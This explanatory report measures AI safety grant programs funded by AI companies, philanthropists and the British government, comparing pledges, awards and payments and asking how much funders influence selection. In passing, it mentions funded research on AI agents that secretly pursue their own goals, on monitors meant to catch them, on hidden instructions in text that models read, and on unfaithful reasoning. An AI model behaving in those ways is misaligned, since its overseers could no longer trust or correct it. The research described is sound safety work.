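# The size of AI safety grant programs funded by AI companies and technology philanthropists

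## What counts as an AI safety grant program and how its size is measured

An AI safety grant program pays researchers outside the leading AI companies to study how to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some work on alignment, or making an AI system reliably do what its developers and users intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities or build safeguards against misuse. AI companies and people whose wealth comes from technology have launched several of these programs since 2023, and three of them had almost the same stated funding.

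In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on keeping AI systems safe once they are much smarter than people. Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit that Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2024, announced a $10 million program in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025).

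AI companies put less than the $30 million sum of these figures into outside safety research, because the figures measure different things and include Schmidt money. The AI Safety Fund's figure was a pledge, an amount funders say they will give before anyone has chosen the recipients. Schmidt Sciences' figure was a total of awards, which are amounts promised to named recipients. By July 2025, it had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects. Schmidt money went into all three programs, since the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt Sciences among that fund's backers too.

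### Who pays, and why companies pay outsiders

AI companies fund safety grants directly and through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them founded. Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies give money that mostly came from technology fortunes. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds shares in OpenAI, so its assets grow with the company's value. Governments also fund grants, most visibly the British government through its AI Security Institute.

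The companies fund outside safety research as well as employing safety researchers of their own. OpenAI explained why in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced a $7.5 million grant. It said companies are best placed to do work that needs a lot of computing and access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, but have no such advantage in much conceptual and theoretical work. It also said outside groups should already be trying other methods in case today's main ones stop working on more capable systems.

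The Forum also wants independent, standardized evaluations, and a company that grades its own models has an obvious conflict of interest. OpenAI also wanted to bring new people into the field, and told applicants for its Fast Grants that they needed no experience in alignment. All of these are motives that the funders themselves describe. A grant program is also good publicity, which gives funders a reason to announce the largest number they can defend.

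### From pledge to payment

The AI Safety Fund had a different size at each step. Even the pledge had two figures on the day it was announced. The Frontier ModelForum gave it as "more than $10 million", but it was $10 million in the summary at the top of OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023).

Six months later the fund made its first grants. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that then ran the fund, chose researchers it had approached itself. The fund did not hold an open competition until November 2024, when it published a request for proposals (RFP) inviting researchers to apply on stated subjects. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project for up to a year of work. The fund aimed to support 8 to 10 projects across biosecurity and cybersecurity,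 which would total $2.8 million to $6 million at those amounts. This estimate excludes proposals on AI agents and synthetic content, which the fund also invited.

Proposals were due on January 20, 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. The awards followed on December 11, 2025, more than two years after the pledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. That averages a little over $450,000 each, but the Forum gave no individual amounts.

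The last step is disbursement, when money reaches the recipient. The Forum wrote that the grantees "have received" the $5 million, which could mean that they had been paid or only that they had been awarded the money. Applicants had to be able to sign a grant agreement, and funders often pay in installments under such agreements, so some of the money may not have been paid yet. The Forum also mentioned remaining funds for narrower projects but didn't say how much was left.

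The amount a grant program awards can differ considerably from the amount it pays out. Most funders publish only the amount awarded, and quoting that figure as spending overstates it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that supports many AI safety projects, publishes both. For the eleven months to March 2024, it recommended $6,290,550 in grants and paid out $5,363,105, leaving about 15% of the recommended money unpaid (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024, *May 2023 to March 2024*). It had accepted 159 applications and paid 141 grants.

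### Support in kind

Funders also give in-kind support, such as computing credits, free access to a model or the time of a company's engineers. This support is hard to value because the announced amount, the cost to the funder and the value to the recipient can all differ. Suppose a company announces a gift of $100,000 in credits to a university lab. The lab uses $40,000 worth at list price before the credits expire, and would have bought only $10,000 worth with its own money. The gift costs the company whatever it takes to run the models for that use, which is less than $40,000 if it normally sells at a profit. To the lab, the gift may be worth little more than $10,000, and the credits can't be used to pay salaries.

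A program's announced total may or may not include computing credits. One example is the Alignment Project, a British government fund for alignment research that opened in July 2025. The government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, described a fund "backed by over £15 million" and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services, but did not specify whether the credits were part of the £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* presented grants, computing and venture capital as parts of one £15 million effort. If that reading is right, as little as about £10 million may have been available in forms other than these credits.

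Sometimes a program's stated size consists entirely of in-kind support. OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program offers $10 million, which Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access* describes as API credits, or prepaid use of OpenAI's models by other software. A program's stated size can also leave in-kind support out. Schmidt Sciences offered its grantees computing from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models, but put no value on either. University researchers often cannot afford these resources, so the resources may matter as much as the cash. In-kind support should be listed beside the cash figure, not added to it, because the combined total has no clear meaning.

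### Counting by who pays

One rule governs the totals from here on: money counts under whoever pays it, not whoever runs the program.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs with administrative help from Renaissance Philanthropy, shows why the rule is needed. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that partners who joined after the launch brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That £5.6 million is OpenAI's $7.5 million grant converted to pounds. Counting by program would make the full £27 million look like British public spending, and adding OpenAI's grant separately would count it twice, making the sum about a fifth too high. Under the rule, the £5.6 million is company money, even though a government body selects the projects.

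Organizations with similar names can fund separate grant programs. OpenAI states that the company, OpenAI Group PBC, funds its mental health research grants, and that these are separate from the OpenAI Foundation's programs.

The rule is hard to apply because it needs a breakdown by funder, which funders rarely publish. The Forum names eight backers of the AI Safety Fund without saying what each gave, though one amount has come out. OpenAI's nonprofit gave the fund $1 million in 2024, according to AllMind's news summary *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*. (The $7.5 million in the title is the nonprofit's total giving for the year and is unrelated to the later grant to the Alignment Project.) For the Fast Grants, the only source for a breakdown is a comment under a forum post, *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*. The commenter wrote that at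 least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, another of Eric Schmidt's philanthropic ventures. If so, OpenAI contributed at most $5 million to its own program. The evidence is thin, but it fits OpenAI's description of a partnership.

### What falls outside

Much larger sums than these appear in the news as AI safety money. Four of them need ruling out.

The largest program is OpenAI's. On September 3, 2026, the company committed $1 billion in subsidized access to its cyberdefense tools, along with training and technical support (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026; Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*). Recipients such as water utilities, local governments and community banks will use the tools to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Defending against AI-enabled attacks is a safety purpose in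 a broad sense, but the program does not fund research and provides no cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the $1 billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, which OpenAI wants customers to use up within six months.

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action pays for advocacy. The company gave the group $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July for public education and policy work (Anthropic, 2026). The terms forbid using the money to influence the election of any candidate. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* (2026) called it a donation for "AI safety and policy", which a reader could easily mistake for research funding.

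The $200 million that Anthropic announced on June 10, 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact*, 2026) is harder to exclude because it goes to outside researchers, but it funds work on how society should cope with AI's effect on jobs, not on making AI systems safe. Anthropic's *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), published six weeks later, describes plans to fund trials of retraining, income support and job guarantees, mostly in projects of $5 million to $30 million. A single $30 million project would cost as much as the three $10 million programs combined.

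The OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund is the clearest example of a program that does not count as AI safety grantmaking. It is also one of the few whose pledge can be traced in full to awards. The foundation pledged $50 million in September 2025 and gave $40.5 million to 208 community organizations that December. It awarded the remaining $9.5 million in 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. A second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits on October 1, 2026. The recipients listed in the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) include a Nashville jazz workshop that plans to make its concert archive searchable.

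These four total $1.34 billion, roughly 45 times the combined headline figures of the three $10 million programs. The total depends far more on what counts as an AI safety grant program than on whether size is measured by pledges or payments.

Two smaller programs are borderline cases. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network that will develop ways to measure AI's risks and benefits for children (*Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*). The researchers keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative results. Anthropic is offering $5 million for independent tests of how AI models affect users' wellbeing, for instance when someone turns to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. Grants are typically $500,000 to $1.5 million, plus model access or credits, and Anthropic cannot veto the findings (Vota, 2026, *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail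 Users in Crisis*).

These are AI safety grants in form, since they pay outsiders to measure harm from AI models, and a test of how a model answers a suicidal user plainly concerns serious harm. But the programs at the center of the field deal with systems that escape their developers' intentions or help someone build a weapon, while these deal with ordinary products and vulnerable users. The funders do not separate the two kinds. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) describes a similar program of up to $2 million as part of the company's "broader safety investments". It makes sense to list all three separately. They add up to $9 million at most, so including them would not change the overall total much.

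### Three kinds of evidence

The best evidence of a program's size is a record of the grants it has awarded. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, keeps a public database with the recipient, purpose, amount and date of its grants. Anyone can add up the entries, exclude those that are not for research, and check for duplicates, but they cannot tell from such a database whether the recipients received the money.

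Tax filings can help trace grants. Most tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file a public yearly return called Form 990. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* uses these returns to trace $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit to the Center for AI Safety in 2024. The returns come late: in August 2026, the return on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, which covers a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was for 2024. A company that pays from its own accounts files no Form 990, so a grant from OpenAI Group PBC does not appear there as one from OpenAI's nonprofit would.

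Announcements are available sooner, and for many company programs they are the only source. They show what a funder promised, when, and on what terms. They are weak evidence of what happened afterward, partly because the wording changes over time. When the UK AI Security Institute named its first 60 grantees, it described £27 million as the total funding available. The institute's page *The Alignment Project* now describes £27 million as the amount "awarded" to over 60 projects. Both descriptions may be true, but the wording alone is not enough to confirm that.

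A field total estimates what all funders together spend on AI safety in a year. It is the only measure that can show whether $10 million is a large or small share of that spending. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because whoever compiles it has to combine award records with announcements, decide which spending to include, and decide how to treat credits. Co-funded programs are especially easy to count twice. The AI Safety Fund, for example, could be counted once under its own name and again, in parts, under each of its eight backers.

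## Programs with published award records

The AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science program and the Alignment Project have all named recipients or listed projects. Their announcements don't state how much each recipient or project received, so the only evidence of typical grant size comes from averages, limits in calls for proposals and, in one case, a recipient's website.

### The AI Safety Fund

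Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 along with four philanthropic funders: Eric Schmidt, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Frontier Model Forum described the fund as an important part of keeping a promise its members had made at the White House earlier that year, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in the members' models. That fits the fund's early emphasis on evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

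The first round is poorly documented. The Frontier Model Forum announced it in April 2024 without giving names, numbers or amounts, and promised to publish the awards that July. Two likely recipients appear in the Forum's June 2025 update, *Latest from the FMF*. SecureBio used the fund's support to write a 322-question test on troubleshooting virology experiments. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to measure whether a model could help someone make a bacterial weapon. Both finished in early 2025, when applications for the second round had only just closed, so the money probably came from the first.

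In the same update, the Forum announced that it was funding a large laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure, some with help from an AI model and some with only the internet. The Forum did not give the cost or say whether its share came from the AI Safety Fund. If it did, the roughly $5 million left over from the second round has to cover that share as well as the first round and any running costs.

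The AI Safety Fund's second round is much better documented than its first. The fund opened its biosecurity and cybersecurity competitions on November 18, 2024, and one on AI agents a month later. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project in biosecurity and cybersecurity, and up to $500,000 for work on agents. The average award was a little over $450,000, as one would expect from those limits. The fund made 11 awards from over 100 proposals, a success rate below 11%.

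Applications closed on January 20, 2025, for biosecurity and cybersecurity and on January 31 for agents. The Forum announced the winners on December 11, more than ten months later. Winners may have heard before the public announcement, but the fund limited projects to one year, so the wait could have been almost as long as the research. AI companies replaced their leading models in the meantime, so delay matters more in this field than in most.

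Four of the 11 winners are universities, and the rest are nonprofits and companies. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue goals of their own, and Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. SecureBio and Nemesys Insights won again. Judging by the titles the Frontier Model Forum published, about seven projects concern biological or cyber risks, fewer than the 8 to 10 the fund had aimed for. None of the titles mentions watermarks or other ways to authenticate AI-generated content, though the fund had also invited proposals on that subject.

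In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's page for the fund still listed only two rounds of grants, and its latest news was the December 2025 announcement. Almost three years after the pledge, the Forum had published lists of recipients for only about half the money.

### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences named its first 27 projects in February 2025. That July, it reported total funding of more than $10 million for them (Schmidt Sciences, 2025), an average of more than $370,000 per project. It did not give the number of applicants in either announcement, so the program's success rate can't be compared with the AI Safety Fund's.

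The money went largely to methods for testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects on the reliability of AI agents, defenses against hidden instructions in the text a model reads, and whether models score well on tests because they have already seen the answers. Schmidt Sciences' grantees include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI.

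Schmidt Sciences later added another cohort but gave no total for it. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) invited proposals on models that use extra computing power to reason step by step before they answer, and offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months. Researchers first submitted an idea of up to 500 words, and Schmidt Sciences then asked some of them for full proposals. The program's website now lists 20 projects, several of them on whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. If auditors could trust that reasoning, they could read it for signs of bad intent.

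Twenty grants at the maximum would total $10 million. The actual total is probably lower, since Schmidt Sciences warned applicants that some projects might need much less. The only amount on record comes from a recipient. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan for work on whether models reason toward conclusions they already favor. If that grant was typical, the cohort received about $6 million. One grant is a weak basis for an estimate, so it is safest to say that the two cohorts together received more than $10 million and probably less than about $20 million.

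The 2026 call could lead to much more funding than either earlier cohort received. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million and grants of $1 million to $5 million or more, each lasting one to three years. One $5 million grant would equal half of the first cohort's total funding, though Schmidt Sciences gave no overall budget in the call. Schmidt Sciences said it preferred the larger grants and proposals that focus on a few core questions rather than touch on many. The call covers why models learn goals their developers did not intend, how to measure and correct this, and how people can oversee AI systems that outperform them.

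Proposals were due on May 17, 2026, and Schmidt Sciences planned to decide that summer. It had not put any winners in its public list of projects by September. In mid-November, the news on the Schmidt Sciences website included 28 new fellows in another AI program and $10 million for AI in the humanities, but no awards from this call. That does not mean that nobody has won. Caliskan's lab announced her 2025 award only in April 2026, so Schmidt Sciences may well have chosen recipients without publicizing them. Until it does, the call adds nothing that anyone can count. (Nor does the separate call on multi-agent safety that Schmidt Sciences co-funds, for which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* set a deadline of August 8, 2026.)

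### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project drew by far the most applicants. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) received more than 800 applications for the project from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 59% of the shortlist and less than 7.5% of all applications. Individual grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to OpenAI.

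The Alignment Project's selection process was also faster than the AI Safety Fund's. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a deadline of September 10, 2025, and allowed a week to assess the initial applications. Shortlisted researchers then had four weeks to develop their proposals with one of the institute's research sponsors. The institute expected to decide by mid-November and announced the awards on February 20, 2026, a little over five months after the deadline.

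Many of the projects come from fields that had little to do with AI safety until recently. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what they should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. Another award went to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The first Schmidt cohort also included Bengio and a project with almost the same aim. Adding up awards across programs therefore overstates the number of separate research groups, even where the funding is separate.

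#### Is £27 million the fund or the awards?

Reports differ on whether £27 million was the size of the whole fund or the amount the 60 projects received. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* describes it as money to be made available through the fund, with a second round still to come. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, covering the same announcement, says £27 million was available and was "backing some 60 projects", which readers could easily take to mean that the projects had received all of it.

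The average grant size does not show whether the £27 million total includes £5 million in Amazon computing credits. The average across 60 grants is £450,000, which is well within the usual range, and subtracting the credits lowers it to about £367,000, which is just as plausible.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was planning to take applications for another round that summer. This is the best evidence that £27 million was the whole fund, because the institute would have needed money left for a second round. But the round did not open, and by August the institute considered it "unlikely" that it would run a similar program in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The first round may have used nearly all the money, perhaps because the institute spent OpenAI's gift on more of the proposals it already had, or the institute may have changed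 its plans. The 60 awards probably account for a large part of the £27 million, which is best treated as an upper limit on their value.

### Counting the same money twice

Adding up the amounts in press releases would badly overstate the funding for alignment research, even if the Alignment Project were the only fund counted more than once. The British government launched it in July 2025 with £15 million, about $20 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its gift. Schmidt Sciences announced the same day that it was joining a coalition that would direct up to $20 million to alignment research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, advertised a call worth over £15 million. Announcements in February 2026 included a $7.5 million gift from OpenAI and a new total of £27 million, or about $36 million. These five figures add up to about $104 million, nearly three times the size of the fund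 they all describe.

The £27 million is hard to divide by payer because UK AISI lists the backers without saying what each gave. OpenAI's £5.6 million is 21% of the total and nearly half of the £12 million that the institute added in February. The other £6.4 million came from sources that probably include Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment funds. The original £15 million came from the British government and nine partners, including Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences and Amazon. If Amazon's credits are counted at their full £5 million, Amazon and OpenAI account for 39% of the fund. With the contributions from Anthropic and Microsoft added, companies may account for half of a program that looks publicly funded.

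Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have backed both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. OpenAI's known cash contributions to the two programs total $8.5 million, including $1 million from its nonprofit. Outsiders cannot calculate equivalent totals for the other three funders.

Funders of the three programs have explicitly matched a little over $15 million in cash to published lists of awards, with $5 million from the AI Safety Fund's second round and $10 million from Schmidt Sciences' first cohort. The total rises to about $66 million if it includes the whole AI Safety Fund, the maximum for Schmidt Sciences' 20 later projects, and all of the Alignment Project. The Alignment Project accounts for most of the difference, so a figure for it from the British government would narrow the gap more than any other disclosure.

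### Funder influence on selection

An AI company that pays for research on its own products has a reason to prefer some findings to others. It can act on that preference by limiting what researchers may study or by letting people who depend on the company choose the projects, even if it never rejects a critical proposal.

The AI Safety Fund limited its first round to research on deployed versions of frontier models, meaning those already released. There is a practical case for this, since outside researchers seldom have access to anything else, and flaws in released models affect the most people. But the limit ruled out work on models before release, when a bad result could still delay a launch, and it left little room for theory or for experiments on small models that researchers can train themselves.

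The restriction was not a fixed condition of the companies' funding. The AI Safety Fund kept it in its cybersecurity and agents competitions but relaxed it for biosecurity, where the fund also accepted work on specialized tools for designing biological molecules and on safeguards that still work after someone modifies an open-weight model.

The change of management is a more serious concern. The Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund until 2025, so the Frontier Model Forum could describe it as "administered independently". AI companies still had some role, since the advisory committee was to include their experts alongside independent ones. But applicants in the second round had a written assurance that the fund was independent of its funders and that criticizing them would not rule out an award. Then Meridian closed, and the fund passed to the Forum, an industry body founded by four of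 the fund's funders. In its notice of the handover, the fund presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage.

A body close to the companies knows which problems they are stuck on and can get researchers access to models, but it cannot also be independent of them. When the Forum announced the winners, it did not repeat the earlier assurance of independence or say whether Meridian had chosen them before Meridian closed. The list of winners gives little cause for suspicion, since it includes projects that look for dangerous abilities and scheming in AI models, which are unflattering subjects for the funders. A proper test would compare the winners with the rejected proposals, but the Forum has published only the winners. The risk of company influence is greater for the remaining money, because the Forum now decides which bottlenecks are urgent and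 has not announced an open competition for it.

OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was better protected against funder influence. The company stated that its money would not influence the selection process and would pay for more proposals that had already passed review. The timetable supports this, since shortlisted researchers were due to submit full proposals by October 15, 2025, four months before OpenAI announced the gift. A government institute also ran the review. OpenAI could have discussed the gift with the institute earlier, but to favor particular projects it would still have had to influence outside reviewers and a moderation board.

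Influence on the project's general direction is harder to rule out. Its advisory board, which guides strategy, includes Zico Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board and holds a Schmidt Sciences grant. Bengio, whose nonprofit won an award, is also on the advisory board. These ties don't show that anyone steered money to a particular project, and few senior experts in such a small field are without them. But a promise that a gift has no effect on selection covers only one way a company can affect what gets funded. A company can also do so through access to its models. Schmidt Sciences chooses its own grantees with the help of external reviewers, but some grantees rely on OpenAI for free use of the models they are testing.

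The companies are now more closely involved in choosing projects at the AI Safety Fund than at the other two programs. The fund also has the smallest stated total of the three, as the table shows.

| | AI Safety Fund | Schmidt Sciences' AI safety science program | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and four philanthropic funders | Schmidt Sciences, with in-kind support from the Center for AI Safety and OpenAI | UK AISI, OpenAI (£5.6 million) and 14 other backers |
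| Total | Over $10 million pledged; over $5 million awarded in second round | Over $10 million awarded to first cohort; no total for 2025 call | £27 million (about $36 million) available; value of awards not stated |
| Dates | Pledge October 2023; grants April 2024 and December 2025 | First cohort February 2025; further calls in 2025 and 2026 | Launch July 2025; awards February 2026 |
| Applicants | Over 100 in second round | Not stated | Over 800 |
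| Awards | 11 in second round | 27 in first cohort; 20 from 2025 call; none announced from 2026 call | 60 |
| Typical grant | About $450,000 | About $370,000 in first cohort; up to $500,000 in 2025 call | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Subjects | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents | Testing language models; safety of models that reason step by step | Alignment, including mathematics, economics and cognitive science |

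## Programs known mainly from funders' announcements

OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, two months after the AI Safety Fund and with the same headline figure of $10 million. The terms it offered are the best-documented part of the program. The same is true of several newer programs, including two backed by shares in AI companies, whose stated amounts run to tens of billions of dollars.

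### Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. At that size, $10 million would pay for between five and 100 grants. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs.

The money was for research on supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. At the time, companies relied heavily on human feedback to train models to behave well. OpenAI expected this to break down once a model could, for example, write a million lines of code that no person could reliably check. It wanted researchers to study weak-to-strong generalization, which is how a strong model behaves when a weaker supervisor trains it. It also wanted work on reading models' internals, perhaps to build a lie detector, and on using AI to help people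 judge the output of other AI systems.

OpenAI did not say how much of the money came from Eric Schmidt. The forum commenter who put his share at half or more also described OpenAI as "publicising and administrating" the grants, which would mean that OpenAI ran the whole program.

Applications closed on February 18, 2024, according to the grant directory Granted AI. OpenAI had promised to answer within four weeks, so applicants should have heard by mid-March. Two months later, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI had probably chosen the grantees by then, but a one-year fellowship would have had most of its term left. Other OpenAI staff would have had to make any remaining payments and read the grantees' quarterly progress reports.

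#### Tracing the grants through research papers

OpenAI expected grantees to make their results public when their grants ended, so research papers are a good place to look for independent evidence of payment. Researchers usually thank their funders in a paper's acknowledgements, and they have little reason to thank one that never paid. A paper that credits the Fast Grants is therefore good evidence that at least some money arrived.

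Counting such papers would not give the program's size, because acknowledgements rarely state amounts and one grant can lead to several papers. Some authors thank only "OpenAI", which could mean a Fast Grant, free credits or something else. A failed project may produce no paper, and a student may credit a fellowship in a thesis that a search of papers would miss. A search could establish a minimum number of grantees, but not whether they received $10 million or how much of it was Schmidt's.

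### Newer calls for proposals

The largest recent funding call with an AI company among its funders is for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), published on June 11, offers researchers up to $10 million. DeepMind's partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, also supports the call.

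Most safety tests examine one model at a time. Agents that behave well alone could still cause trouble together, for instance by setting off a sudden, unintended burst of economic activity. The funders want realistic test environments, such as simulated marketplaces, and research on how groups of agents acquire abilities that no single agent has. They also want tests of the systems agents use to identify and trust one another, and ways to monitor large numbers of agents after release.

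There is a good case for paying outsiders to do this, because the agents will come from different companies and no one developer can study the whole system using only its own products. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects market forces to solve only some of the problems and hopes the grants will address the rest.

DeepMind's figure of $10 million is a maximum. The foundation's headline, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026), leaves out "up to", and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven described a "$10 million funding pot". The funders could spend much less if they find too few strong proposals. Applications closed in early August, and the funders expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026.

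Google's share of the $10 million is also unclear because DeepMind gave no breakdown. DeepMind linked the call to existing programs at Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, so some of the money may come from budgets that those funders had already announced. Any money from ARIA counts as government spending.

#### Credits from Thinking Machines

In August 2026, Thinking Machines Lab made a smaller offer consisting only of credits, worth up to $50,000 per project, for Tinker, its service for training and adapting AI models. The company had just released two open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This makes them useful to researchers but also lets attackers try to remove their safeguards.

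Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) suggests several projects that depend on this kind of access. Researchers could try to build safeguards that survive further training, or teach a model to defend computer systems and then measure whether it also gets better at attacking them. They could also study why training a model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior in unrelated ones.

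These credits may be worth close to their list price to the researchers who receive them. Someone studying whether retraining removes a model's safeguards, for example, would otherwise have to pay to retrain models. But the grants will mostly help people who already have a job or another funder.

The size of the program can't be calculated from the limit per project alone. Ten grants at the maximum would be worth $500,000 at list price, and a hundred would be worth $5 million.

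### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants

In late 2025, the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", its term for reducing the risks of AI. It did not say how quickly it would give the money away, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) pointed out.

In mid-2026, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the first figure for resilience alone. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was working to finalize more than $130 million in resilience grants. The foundation seems to have had recipients in mind but had not finished the agreements, so the money was more than a pledge but not yet an award. Zaremba added that the foundation expected to invest more than $1 billion across several programs over the next year, a pace at which the $25 billion would last about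 25 years.

#### How much is for safety research?

Zaremba listed four areas for the resilience program: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI model safety and the effects of AI on young people. He did not say in the essay how the $130 million would be divided among them. If it were split equally, model safety would receive about $32 million, close to the size of the entire Alignment Project.

Model safety is the area closest to what the programs in the previous section fund. The foundation wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and more alignment research. The other areas also include some safety research. Work on stopping people from using AI to design a pathogen would count as a safeguard against misuse, but better indoor air cleaning, which the foundation also wants to support, would not. Even with a full breakdown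 by area, some grants would therefore have to be classified individually.

The program is deliberately broad. Zaremba compared AI to fire and electricity, which became safer through building codes, fire departments and independent testing laboratories as well as better engineering. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as only part of the problem. This is a reasonable view of the risks, but it means the program's total is a poor measure of spending on alignment.

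The foundation planned to publish the grants "soon". On October 1, 2026, the AI Resilience link on the OpenAI Foundation's homepage still led to Zaremba's essay, and the recent news there included no list of resilience grants. The foundation had been more open about its other programs. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) described several recipients of its more than $125 million in grants for health data, and the foundation named all 163 nonprofits in the second round of its People-First AI Fund. It also appointed Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, to its board that month. His appointment may lead to more money for model safety, but it is little help in understanding the grants already under way.

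#### What the tax filing adds

A tax filing that became public in December 2026 shows that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The first People-First awards account for $40.5 million of this, so the foundation can have given very little to safety research that year.

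The same filing valued its holdings in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of the year, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. Its grants for the year were about 0.025% of that total.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on *The New York Times*, reports that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had already paid several hundred million dollars. These figures are unusually useful because they separate approval from payment. They suggest that the foundation's forecast of $1 billion a year was realistic.

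The totals cover every program, however, and safety may be a small part of them. The foundation had announced $100 million for life sciences in April, $125 million for health data and $50 million for the second People-First round. Together these come to $275 million, more than twice the resilience grants that Zaremba described. The other approvals could include more resilience grants, but the totals don't show whether they do.

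### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On paper, Anthropic's fund is worth more than the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment. On October 18, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026)). Eight days later, it filed the documents for its stock market listing and reported that it had contributed 846,840,960 shares (Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026)).

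Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which made the fund's stake worth about $70.3 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), which raised the stake's value to about $75.3 billion. Every $1 change in the share price changes the stake's value by about $847 million, many times the combined size of the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences' program and the Alignment Project.

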